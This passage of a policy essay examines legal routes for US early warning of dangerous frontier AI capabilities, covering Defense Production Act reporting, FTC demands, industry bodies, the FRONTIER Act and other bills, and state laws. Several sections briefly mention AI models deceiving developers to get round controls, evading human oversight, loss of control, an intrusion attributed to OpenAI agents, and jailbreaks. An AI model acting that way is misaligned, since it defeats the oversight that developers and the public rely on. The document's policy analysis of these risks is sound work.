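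The claim that the Act is only for emergencies is weak. Bullock finds nothing in it that forbids continuous surveys or limits them to defence production. Congress declared in section 2 that agencies buying for national defence should "continuously assess" what industry can produce, "under both peacetime and emergency conditions". Presidents of both parties have also used the Act for non-military purposes, for example to supply California with natural gas during the energy crisis of 2000–2001.

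Trump has gone further in the same direction. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes $42 million for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York and up to $425 million for upgrades to 13 coal-fired power plants. In *The Defense Production Act*, Grabow (2026) objects that administrations of both parties have turned the Act into a general tool for intervening in the economy. Those projects rely on the Act's subsidy powers, so they do not show that Section 705 covers AI tests. Still, an administration that counts a gas pipeline as national defence would find it hard to deny that an AI model able to attack the power grid is a defence matter.

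The objection about purpose is more serious. A survey of American factories' capacity to make shells clearly concerns the industrial base, but a test of whether a chatbot helps an amateur make a pathogen measures a danger to the public rather than industry's capacity to supply the armed forces.

When BIS proposed the rule, it said the armed forces might soon build these models into military equipment, signals intelligence devices and cybersecurity software, so the government had to know whether the models were safe and reliable. BIS said the government also had to know whether to encourage companies to develop more of them. Bullock adds that national defence, as Congress defined it, includes protecting critical infrastructure. He concludes that critics can reasonably call the rule bad policy but will struggle to show that it is illegal.

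That conclusion is more convincing for some reports than for others. Cyber reports fit the Act well. Title I lets a president require companies to accept priority contracts for national defence, such as the one CISA arranges in the cyber scenario in the Federation of American Scientists memo. Officials need to know what each model can do before they place such a contract, so collecting that information is plausibly part of administering the Act.

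BIS can justify requiring loss-of-control reports with its point about reliability, since the Pentagon would not want to buy a model that attacks systems without being told to. Reports on biological weapons are harder to justify. BIS would have to rely on the terms "homeland security" and emergency preparedness, and a sceptical judge could answer that these terms describe what industry must be able to support, without making every public danger a question about industry.

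Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), courts also no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. The words "in his discretion" give the president some room to decide what information he needs, but a court would decide for itself what the Act is for.

### Major questions and compelled speech

A developer could also invoke the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it decides a matter of vast economic and political significance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court applied the doctrine to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from relying on a little-used part of the Clean Air Act to shift electricity generation away from coal. The developer would argue that BIS was likewise using an old law to claim new power over a new industry.

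The comparison is not very close. BIS proposed only to ask companies questions, and they could have kept training and releasing whatever models they liked. Bullock describes the burden as an email or two every few months, which probably understates the work of answering the questions but gives a fair sense of the scale. Congress also explicitly gave presidents the power to require reports.

The argument would be stronger if officials used the answers to press a company to hold back a model, because a judge might then see the reporting rule as a licensing system that Congress never approved.

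Companies have had some success challenging disclosure laws under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as restrict it. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court sided with the social media company X against a California law that required platforms to report how they defined and handled subjects such as hate speech and disinformation. The state would have published the reports.

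Reports under Section 705 are easier to defend because they are mostly factual and officials keep them confidential. Banks and drug makers routinely file comparable reports with their regulators. The reports become harder to defend if BIS asks for opinions, such as how a company weighs the benefits of a release against the danger to the public. BIS could avoid most of this problem by asking which tests the developer ran and what the results were.

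Bullock thinks a lawsuit against the rule would probably have to come from one of the developers subject to it. He found no objection to compulsory reporting as such in the public comments that leading developers sent to BIS. Anthropic asked for reports twice a year instead of quarterly, more time to answer, changes to some definitions and secure handling of its answers. OpenAI wanted BIS to collect only standardised information relevant to national security and to use it only to ensure that safe and reliable AI remained available.

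Those comments are good evidence that neither company wanted to fight the proposal in October 2024, but not of how either would respond in 2026. Both had been expecting the proposal for a year and had already promised to share similar information voluntarily. A company that the government had since threatened or punished might decide differently, and it would take only one developer to bring a lawsuit.

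A narrow rule would have the best chance in court. If BIS asked about cyber capabilities and threats to infrastructure, and explained how the answers would guide priority contracts or defence purchases, it could base nearly every question on specific words in the Act. The 2024 proposal's open-ended list of subjects was convenient for officials, but it was the part most open to legal challenge.

### Notice, comment and paperwork

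Even a plainly legal rule takes time to make. Under section 709 of the Defense Production Act, officials have to publish a proposed regulation, allow at least 30 days for public comment and respond to the comments in the final version. They can issue a temporary regulation without that wait if they find that "urgent and compelling circumstances" make waiting impracticable. An announcement like Anthropic's about Mythos in April 2026 might justify such a finding, but a general worry about future models probably would not.

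The Paperwork Reduction Act of 1995 adds another step. An agency that wants to put the same questions to ten or more people or companies within a year must normally invite comments for 60 days, then submit the questions to the White House budget office, which allows another 30 days for comment before it approves them. If the agency skips this process, it cannot penalise anyone for failing to answer.

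BIS probably can't count on staying under the limit, even though only five to ten developers are likely to report in the early years. The budget office's regulations presume that questions addressed to most of an industry reach ten or more companies, as does any reporting duty in a general rule. The office can approve urgent requests faster, for up to six months at a time. BIS also holds a standing approval for its industrial-base surveys, so a one-off survey like the one in January 2024 is the quickest way to begin.

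Biden's experience suggests that a permanent rule takes more than a year. Almost fifteen months after he ordered the reports, BIS had completed one survey and published one proposal. Trump's officials took about two months in 2026 to finish their voluntary framework.

### Whether Section 705 is still in force

As of early December 2026, section 705 is in force, but only until December 11. Congress has always set a date on which most of the Act's powers, including section 705, end unless lawmakers renew them. *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) lists the few exempt provisions, which include the protection for people who comply with orders, section 708 on voluntary agreements between companies, and the review of foreign investments.

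Congress used to renew the Act for five or six years at a time. The last long renewal expired on September 30, 2025, during a dispute over government funding, and the powers lapsed for about six weeks. Congress revived them on November 12 in the law that reopened the government, *Public Law 119-37* (2025), but only until the end of January 2026. In December 2025, Congress extended the powers again, to September 30, 2026.

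Congress then moved the date by another ten weeks, from September 30 to December 11, 2026, in a bill that also extends programmes for grain inspection and African trade (Congressional Record, 2026). Trump signed it on September 2, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026).

Whether the Act stays in force after December 11 depends on negotiations that were still going on in late November. Government funding expires the same day, and *White House Sends Congress 'Anomalies' Requests for Stopgap Funding* (Rosenberg, 2026) describes lawmakers discussing another short-term spending bill. That bill would renew the Act only if lawmakers included a separate clause, as they did in September.

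If Congress let the Defense Production Act lapse, government lawyers would have one argument left for new demands, because Congress wrote Section 705 so that a president could keep collecting information for two years after the Act ended. But the sunset clause ends the whole title that contains Section 705, apart from the exempt provisions, so a developer that received a new demand during a lapse would have good grounds to contest it. The government could still prosecute a refusal that happened before the lapse, because Congress preserved cases over earlier violations.

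The 2025 lapse did not harm AI reporting, because no reporting rule existed by then. If BIS had finished its rule, the government could have missed one of its four yearly reports because of the six weeks without legal authority. An early-warning system should not depend on a power that Congress has renewed three times in ten months, each time for less than a year.

A House bill, the DPA Modernization Act (H.R. 7688), would extend the Defense Production Act to September 30, 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026, but by mid-August no senator had introduced a companion bill, according to the Congressional Research Service. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

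Several of the bill's other changes would affect AI reports, although its drafters were mostly concerned with minerals, medical supplies and loans. It would raise the maximum fine for refusing to provide information, and for leaking it, from $10,000 to $100,000. It would also create a committee of officials to study how emerging technologies, including AI and biotechnology, affect national defence. Officials could then argue that they need developers' reports to do a job Congress has given them.

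The bill would also add preparation for public health emergencies to the definition of national defence, which would help to justify questions about biological weapons. But it could further weaken the case for cyber reports. A president could impose priority contracts only to deal with a national emergency or natural disaster that he had declared, or a public health emergency that the health secretary had determined to exist. BIS would then find it harder to argue that it needed routine reports to place such contracts.

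### Reporting duties in federal contracts

The government can also require reports through its contracts, which avoids most of these legal questions because companies agree to the terms when they sign. Defence contractors already have to report cyber incidents affecting their systems within 72 hours of discovering them. An agency buying access to a model could add a similar clause requiring the developer to report dangerous capabilities.

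Such clauses could reach most of the leading AI developers. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. But a contract normally covers the product the agency buys, and the most urgent warnings concern models that are not yet on sale. A developer might agree to report on its unreleased models if the contract were valuable enough, or it might turn the contract down. Anthropic's refusal to accept the Pentagon's terms in 2026 showed that a leading developer will sometimes give up government business.

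A president who ordered every agency to add such a clause would also face legal limits. The procurement law of 1949 lets presidents set policies that make government buying economical and efficient. When Biden used it to require contractors' employees to be vaccinated against COVID-19, several federal appeals courts blocked the requirement because it had too little to do with buying goods and services. A duty to report flaws in the model an agency is using would easily pass that test, but one that covered everything a company learns about its unreleased models might not.

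### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 gives a president wide control over transactions with foreigners once he declares a national emergency over a threat from abroad. He can require anyone involved in such a transaction to keep records and provide complete information about it.

In January 2024 BIS proposed a rule under this power for cloud companies, which rent out computing capacity. They would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained a large AI model that could be useful for cyber attacks. The Biden administration left office without finishing the rule.

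The main limit for an early-warning system is that a foreign party must be involved. The cloud rule could have revealed that a Chinese company was training a model in an American data centre, which a voluntary scheme is unlikely to do. But it would not have covered American developers testing their own models on their own chips, and most early warnings would come from those developers.

The Supreme Court has also read the 1977 Act narrowly. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (February 2026), it ruled six to three that the power to "regulate" imports did not allow Trump to impose tariffs. Because the Act explicitly mentions reports, the ruling does not threaten ordinary demands for information about foreign transactions. But it makes it riskier for a president to declare an emergency over AI and then claim a general power to question domestic developers. Three of the six justices in the majority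 relied on the major questions doctrine, so lawyers challenging a new use of the Defense Production Act would cite the case too.

### The FTC's demands in 2026

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can question AI companies without a new order from the president. Under section 6(b) of its founding law, it can require companies to file annual or special reports about their business even if it does not suspect them of breaking the law. It used this power in January 2024 to ask five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, about investments and partnerships in AI, and in September 2025 to ask seven about chatbots that act as companions. Because each study covered fewer than ten companies, the FTC could proceed without waiting for the budget office's approval.

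In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation of possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported. The agency reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, 2026).

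Those demands may uncover dangerous behaviour that companies never reported. But the investigators are looking for unfair or deceptive practices, so they mostly want to know what a company did and what it told its customers. They have no particular reason to alert a power company to a new hacking capability, and they may keep their files confidential for as long as a case is possible.

A section 6(b) order requiring a handful of developers to report regularly on dangerous capabilities would be more useful for a warning system. The FTC would need technical help from CAISI to understand the answers, and it would have to justify the questions as part of a study of business practices.

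The FTC's chairman also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, which is asking the same companies to report incidents voluntarily. A company's lawyers will probably advise it to say as little as possible if one of the officials receiving its report runs an agency that is investigating it.

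## The case for private coordination and a limited government role

A developer wary of the officials who would read its report might be more willing to send it to a private body. On this view, the government should receive warnings because federal agencies control many of the defences, but it should not run the system or force anyone to use it.

No single group argues for the whole arrangement. Free-market advocates have argued against reporting requirements, and AI companies have designed their own institutions. Kraprayoon and colleagues described a private coordinator in 2024, but only as a fallback in case the government could not create an office.

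### Objections to reporting duties

Americans for Prosperity, a libertarian campaign group, criticised Biden's 2023 order for invoking the Defense Production Act. The group wrote that AI "is a reality, not an emergency" and that presidents too often use emergency powers to get round Congress. It also complained that Biden seemed to claim authority over developers that had no contract with the government.

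Its sister organisation, Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), asked BIS to withdraw the reporting rule that followed. Thomas Kimbrell, an analyst at the foundation, said the rule would deter innovation, put "sensitive proprietary information at risk" and extend oversight into areas where the government lacked clear authority. He wanted officials to collaborate with companies instead.

The foundation's claim that AI presents no emergency has been harder to maintain since Mythos and the Hugging Face intrusion. But the foundation also objected that BIS would use an emergency power to impose a duty with no end date, and that objection would be just as fair during a crisis. Whether Section 705 is only an emergency power is a separate legal dispute.

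The worry about trade secrets applies mostly to BIS's open-ended questions, because the 2024 early-warning design kept the most valuable secrets out of reports. A private coordinator would not remove the risk, because someone could also steal or leak reports from it.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), a business lobby, told BIS that the case for quarterly reports was too weak and recommended annual ones. Annual reports would reduce paperwork, but a developer can train and release several models in a year, so BIS would get many warnings only after the models were released.

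Companies also know more than officials do about their own models. In the Federation of American Scientists memo, Kraprayoon and colleagues concede that industry and civil society hold much of the expertise on advanced models and that the government will need time to build its own. The government does, however, hold much of the knowledge about weapons.

### The coalition's request for publication

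Some critics worry more about the freedom that secret rules give officials than about the burden of reporting. The September letter asking the White House to publish its testing framework came from more than 25 organisations on the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group.

Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that secrecy entrenches the biggest labs and leaves everyone else without knowledge of the rules. The White House had largely left smaller and open-source developers out of its preview. A company that has seen the rules can plan its tests and launch dates around them, while a competitor that hasn't must guess.

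The letter supports only part of the case for a limited government role. Publication would reduce officials' discretion but leave them in charge of the tests.

### A coordinator outside government

The 2024 memo suggests two possible homes for an independent coordinator: MITRE, a non-profit research company, and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Both have experience with federally funded research and development centres, which private institutions run for government agencies under long-term agreements. Federal procurement rules require these centres to act independently and in the public interest. The centres can also see sensitive government and company data that ordinary contractors cannot.

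A developer could therefore give its test results to an institution that neither regulates it nor sells a competing model. Both organisations have also done similar work. The institute's CERT Coordination Center has taken reports of software flaws since 1988 and put the people who find them in touch with the companies that can fix them. MITRE runs the catalogue that gives each publicly known flaw a unique number, so that everyone can tell which flaw is being discussed.

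Their experience would help less when a company failed to act. The CERT Coordination Center normally publishes a flaw 45 days after first trying to contact the maker, which gives a slow company a reason to hurry. A coordinator for AI capabilities could rarely threaten to publish, because announcing that a certain model can design dangerous viruses would alert the people the coordinator was trying to keep uninformed.

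A private coordinator could start without a law or an executive order and could probably hire specialists faster than an agency. Kraprayoon and colleagues still prefer a government office because protecting the public is the government's job and some expertise and legal powers, for example on biological weapons, are hard to find outside government. A private coordinator might also need protection from antitrust suits if it passed information between rival developers.

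### What the Frontier Model Forum's members share

The Frontier Model Forum, which leading AI companies launched in July 2023, already runs a private exchange among its members. In March 2025 they all signed an agreement on what to tell one another. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it covers:

- weaknesses in models, such as "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards
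- attempts to break into models or tamper with them, and who might be responsible
- capabilities that could cause widespread harm, including skill at cyber attacks, knowledge useful for biological weapons, and the ability to act autonomously

The last item is the one an early-warning system needs. Sharing is voluntary. The Forum spent about a year working out the scope of sharing and its legal protections with its members' experts and lawyers.

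Little information about this sharing is public. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had shared information of all these kinds and used it to make their models safer. It mentioned collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The exchange also helped the Forum write guidance and build test datasets for questions that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. The Forum gave no figures, and no example of a member warning the others about a dangerous capability in its own unreleased model.

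Competitors have a reason to share jailbreaks, since one that works on one company's model may work on another's. A new capability is more awkward to share because it shows rivals how far ahead a company is. The Forum's record is therefore good evidence that rivals can exchange security information in confidence, but it is little help in predicting whether they would report a new capability early.

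Other developers are also only some of the defenders who need warnings. If one Forum member told another that its model could break into water systems, water utilities would still not know. Chris Meserole, the Forum's director, seems to recognise this problem. He testified in June that he had joined the Forum because he believed policymakers and the public would need trusted channels for information about frontier AI (Meserole, 2026).

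The Frontier Model Forum (2026) also noted in May that developers can informally brief officials about a new capability or early test results. In February, it had planned to first try sharing with frontier companies outside its membership, then set up further channels, including with governments, as needed.

### Google's proposal and the planned standards authority

AI companies have also proposed bodies that would set rules for the industry. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the positions of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI and finds varied proposals without clear rules.

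Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (June 2026) makes one of the more detailed proposals for private coordination, a "frontier AI regulatory organization" (FARO). Industry would fund it, and its board would include both independent directors and industry representatives. A federal agency, such as the Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department, would supervise it and could veto its decisions. The FARO could pay market salaries, and its staff could hold security clearances.

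Any company that had developed a frontier model would become a member. Google would use the familiar threshold of 10^26 operations at first, then replace it with a test of how much a model could help someone carry out a cyber attack or build a weapon of mass destruction. Before releasing a substantially new model, a developer would declare to the FARO that it had followed its own published safety framework and applied suitable testing standards. Outside auditors would check once a year whether the developer had kept to the framework and report to the FARO in confidence.

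None of this would provide early warning by itself. The declaration would come shortly before release, and the annual audit would at first examine procedures rather than what a model can do. For early warning, Google would rely on direct contact between developers and the government, with early access to models as in Executive Order 14409. The FARO would mainly contribute common tests, which would let officials compare results across developers.

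Google cites the North American Electric Reliability Corporation as a precedent. Power companies created its forerunner in 1968 and for decades followed its standards voluntarily. In August 2003 a blackout cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and investigators found that companies had violated several of the standards. Congress provided for mandatory standards two years later. The history shows that an industry can set up a useful body without a statute, but members may ignore its standards even when compliance is most important.

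Google's other main precedent is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Congress gave the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission a similar role over electricity standards, although Fortune (2026) describes the SEC as the only federal agency with explicit statutory power to delegate authority to self-regulators. No comparable statute exists for AI.

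Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a FINRA-style body on July 14, 2026, and Bloomberg reported three days later that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, developed with the treasury secretary's involvement (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy). The plan stalled when a draft order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026).

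Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then decided to go ahead without government oversight. OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that the three were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch it by early 2027.

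The new authority would write rules for reporting safety incidents, support outside testing before release and certify auditors, according to 李 in the Chinese financial outlet Wallstreetcn (*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*). The planners had not settled whether it would test models itself or how it would divide that work with CAISI. They did not expect Meta and many open-source developers to be in the first round of assessments. Rules for reporting incidents would not cover newly discovered capabilities, so the authority would need a separate rule for those.

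### What an agency could give without a new law

An agency with suitable funds could hire MITRE or the Software Engineering Institute to receive, check and forward reports. Procurement law allows agencies to give work to federally funded research centres without open competition, which would save time. The contractor could recommend that CISA act on a report, but procurement law reserves such decisions for officials.

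A grant would suit a project that mainly served the public rather than the agency, such as a university's reporting desk for independent researchers. The agency would have less control over the project and would need existing statutory authority to make grants for that purpose. NIST has broad authority to fund work that advances its mission.

Agencies can also lend staff. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, a CAISI tester could work at Carnegie Mellon for up to two years, extendable to four. The Frontier Model Forum probably could not borrow a tester, because the law covers universities, federally funded research centres and certain non-profits that advise or do research for governments and universities.

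Even with all this help, a private coordinator could not compel a developer to report. An agency cannot solve this by founding a corporation to act on its behalf, because that requires specific authorisation from Congress.

The coordinator would also have no right to classified intelligence on threats. Staff who need security clearances can get them through a contract, and many people at MITRE already have them, but the government decides what each person may see. The coordinator might learn that a model can attack water systems without learning that a hostile state is already probing them. It would then have trouble judging which reports were urgent.

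Federal support can also end abruptly. In April 2025 MITRE warned that its contract to run the catalogue of software flaws was about to expire, and CISA extended it at the last moment.

### Who pays the coordinator

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, doubts that AI companies will put the public first if they police themselves. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, he wants outside rules to ensure that they do. An industry-funded coordinator would face the same conflict between public and company interests whenever a serious warning threatened to delay a product from one of its largest funders.

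Funders could also shape the rules to keep competitors out. 李 reports that some people in the industry expect the planned authority to become a barrier to entry, especially for open-source developers. The left-right coalition made much the same complaint about the White House framework, so moving the work to a private body would not automatically make it fairer to small companies.

An article in Tech Policy Press objects that Google is helping to define what counts as an AI problem. The capability test in Google's proposal illustrates the risk because it covers cyber attacks and weapons but not loss of human control, which OpenAI's agents had shown by July to be a practical concern.

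Defenders of industry bodies reply that conflicts of interest can be managed. Google proposes independent directors and a federal veto. Another article from Brookings, the think tank that published Wheeler's, calls Hassabis's proposal "obviously self-serving" but argues that governments could use it to secure standards that go beyond the companies' own interests.

That reply is reasonable for a body with a strong public supervisor. It is much less convincing for the authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, because no agency would have a veto. The objection is weakest against MITRE or the Software Engineering Institute, which would not depend on developers' fees. Either would be a better choice to receive warnings than an industry-funded body, though a developer that distrusts the government might also distrust a coordinator on a federal contract.

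## The case for a warning system created by Congress

Congress could require every developer to report, even those that don't trust the coordinator. It could also fund the office that receives the reports and protect companies from lawsuits for sharing them. The Federation of American Scientists asked for all of this in its 2024 memo. By December 2026 lawmakers had written several serious bills on frontier AI, but most of their reporting rules cover incidents. Few would require a developer to promptly tell anyone about a dangerous capability that has not yet caused an incident.

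### What the researchers asked Congress for

Under the memo's proposal, Congress would fund an office in BIS to receive, sort and forward reports, and would require developers of advanced models to send them. Congress would also name the agencies that lead the working groups.

In 2024 BIS was already receiving developers' reports under Executive Order 14110, but it had neither the assignment nor the staff to coordinate a response, and little of what it learned reached other agencies. A president could have assigned the job by order, but only Congress could provide new money. The researchers estimated $8 million a year for 100 to 1,000 reports, or $8,000 to $80,000 a report. That would cover sorting reports and compliance work, but agencies that had to test a suspected capability would need their own funds. The researchers separately asked Congress to pay for more testing at the institute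 that is now CAISI.

They chose BIS partly because it already handled such reports, but that reason no longer applied once Trump revoked the order. Their other candidates included CAISI's predecessor, which might have worried companies less because it was part of NIST, which is not a regulator.

The revocation also showed why they wanted the reporting duty in a statute, which a new president cannot cancel by order.

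Voluntary reporting also needed legal protection, because companies might otherwise keep quiet for fear of exposing trade secrets or giving a regulator grounds to punish them. The memo therefore proposes that the new office specify when reports are exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records, and adapt existing whistleblower protections. If current law did not provide enough protection, Congress would add more, using the 2015 information-sharing law as a model.

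Since a president can assign the lead agencies alone, a statute would mainly stop a later president from undoing the assignments by order.

The memo does not restrict what companies may build or release. The leading bills of 2026 go much further, which is likely to make reports less candid. A developer has a reason to understate what it found if the office it reports to can block its model.

### The FRONTIER Act

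*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three frontier AI bills as serious contenders in early December. None of them is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the oldest of them in July. Under the July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), any company that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or had started to, would report "critical safety incidents" to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The bill counts four kinds of event as incidents:

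- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft or alteration of them
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident
- loss of control of a model
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

The developer would have 72 hours to report an incident after it had good reason to believe one had occurred. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that an earlier draft allowed 15 days, and that three of the four kinds of incident involve no actual harm. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face intrusion as a loss of control,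 even though nobody was hurt. But a test result showing that a model could break into computer networks would not count as an incident.

The bill could also bring such a result to light by requiring some developers to send the Under Secretary a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The requirement would apply to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years.

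The largest developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also have to hire a licensed private evaluator. If new capabilities overturned the evaluator's earlier finding that the company had its risks under control, the evaluator would have seven days to tell the Under Secretary. It would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the commerce secretary. These duties are the closest the bill comes to requiring a capability report. They work only if the evaluator learns of the new capabilities, and the developer would have to open its records only on request.

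A company that broke the reporting rules could owe up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. Withholding a report for 30 days could therefore cost up to $30 million. The maximum fine under Section 705 is $10,000.

The July text does more to protect reports than to ensure they are used. The Under Secretary would have to review every developer's report and limit access to staff who need to see it. State attorneys general could ask for copies, and Congress and the president would receive an anonymised annual summary from 2028. The reporting sections don't require the office to alert CISA, a hospital or a water utility. The text expressly exempts the evaluators' reports from the Freedom of Information Act but has no similar clause for incident reports.

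Members of the public could report incidents confidentially, though the Under Secretary would not have to read the reports. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that whistleblowers would have no way to report a company for breaking the new rules.

The bill also gives little detail about the office itself. Another LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, points out that a single line in the definitions establishes an office with a long list of duties, many of them due within 180 days. According to a question-and-answer paper from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), Obernolte and Trahan's June discussion draft had given the work to CAISI and authorised $100 million a year for it. That is more than twelve times what the 2024 researchers wanted for their coordinator. An authorisation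 only permits spending, so Congress would still have had to provide the money in a separate law.

Trahan published a summary of a revised version on November 19. The revision sets no binding federal safety standards, and Obernolte has not formally signed on to it.

### The MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act and smaller bills

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, so the regulator would have to learn what the model can do before ruling on the application. That deadline would depend on the developer's release plans, and a developer that kept the model for its own researchers might not apply for months.

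Of the three current bills, the SAFE AI Act would probably give the earliest warning. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published an outline in November and a discussion draft soon afterwards. According to Hashim and colleagues, the bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal as well as external use. These evaluators could find threats themselves without waiting for the company to file a report. The bill would also require incident reports and impose civil penalties, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Maloy, from Utah, is the only Republican formally backing any of the three bills.

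Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it on October 16. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it could make it legally harder than it is now to prevent a dangerous release. The government would have to show a court that a catastrophe was imminent before it could block a model, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). A weak power to block releases would harm early warning less than a weak duty to report, because defenders who receive a report can start patching while the release goes ahead.

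Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, describes his narrower bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act*, as an early-warning mechanism, PYMNTS reported. The Commerce Department would decide which models the bill covers. Developers would report dangerous activity, such as a model trying to evade human oversight, within seven days of discovering it. The department would then have 48 hours to pass the most serious cases to congressional leaders and committee chairs, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*.

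Members of Congress cannot patch a hospital's network, so the department would still need a way to reach people who can. But under Moran's bill, as under the 2024 memo, the government would ask companies for information without gaining a new power to stop their products, so the bill might meet less resistance.

Two other bills would fill specific gaps. One would let developers share information about AI security threats with each other, according to the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026). The bill mainly targets distillation, in which someone trains a copycat model on another model's answers. The other, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would direct CAISI to track how well AI systems can develop their own successors, according to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides. That would give a federal agency part of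 the work on model autonomy, for which the 2024 researchers found no obvious agency.

### State reporting laws

While Congress debates, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require frontier developers to report incidents (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Developers must report severe incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the attorney general can seek civil penalties, according to TechBriefly's *California enacts Transparency in Frontier AI Act SB 53* (2025). Developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent, and a violation can cost up to $1 million, according to *GUARDRAILS Act 2026 Explained*. SB 53 exempts the reports from the state's public records law and lets officials share them with the federal government.

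New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will give developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day and will be the first law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

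These laws define an incident more narrowly than the federal bills do. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the California and New York laws with the June federal draft, finds that the states generally require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property. In California, a stolen model or a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. The main exception to requiring harm is when a model deceives its developer in a way that shows greater catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face intrusion injured nobody, so it probably would not have qualified as a loss of control in California.

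California's quarterly summaries matter more for early warning than its incident reports because they could reveal a dangerous capability before anything has gone wrong. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set.

SB 53 also gives federal agencies a way to create a single reporting channel. California's Office of Emergency Services can, by regulation, designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to the state's incident rules. The document must be intended to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk, and its reporting standards must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. It does not have to require reports to California. A developer that declares it will follow the designated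 document complies with the state's incident-reporting section by meeting the federal standard, and violates state law if it fails to meet that standard.

CAISI or CISA could, without a vote in Congress, publish guidance asking developers to report incidents to a federal office within 15 days. The guidance would not be binding on its own. But if California designated it as an alternative to the state's own reporting rules, a developer that chose to follow it and then failed to report could face a state penalty of up to $1 million.

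This route depends on California, which decides whether to designate the document, and on each developer, which decides whether to use it. An agency could write stricter guidance that also covered dangerous test results, but a developer that disliked the extra work could keep reporting to California instead. The arrangement would not affect duties in New York or Illinois, or replace the quarterly summaries. It would still be an inexpensive way to get incident reports to the federal government, and federal officials could start on it now.

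### A dangerous capability found on January 1

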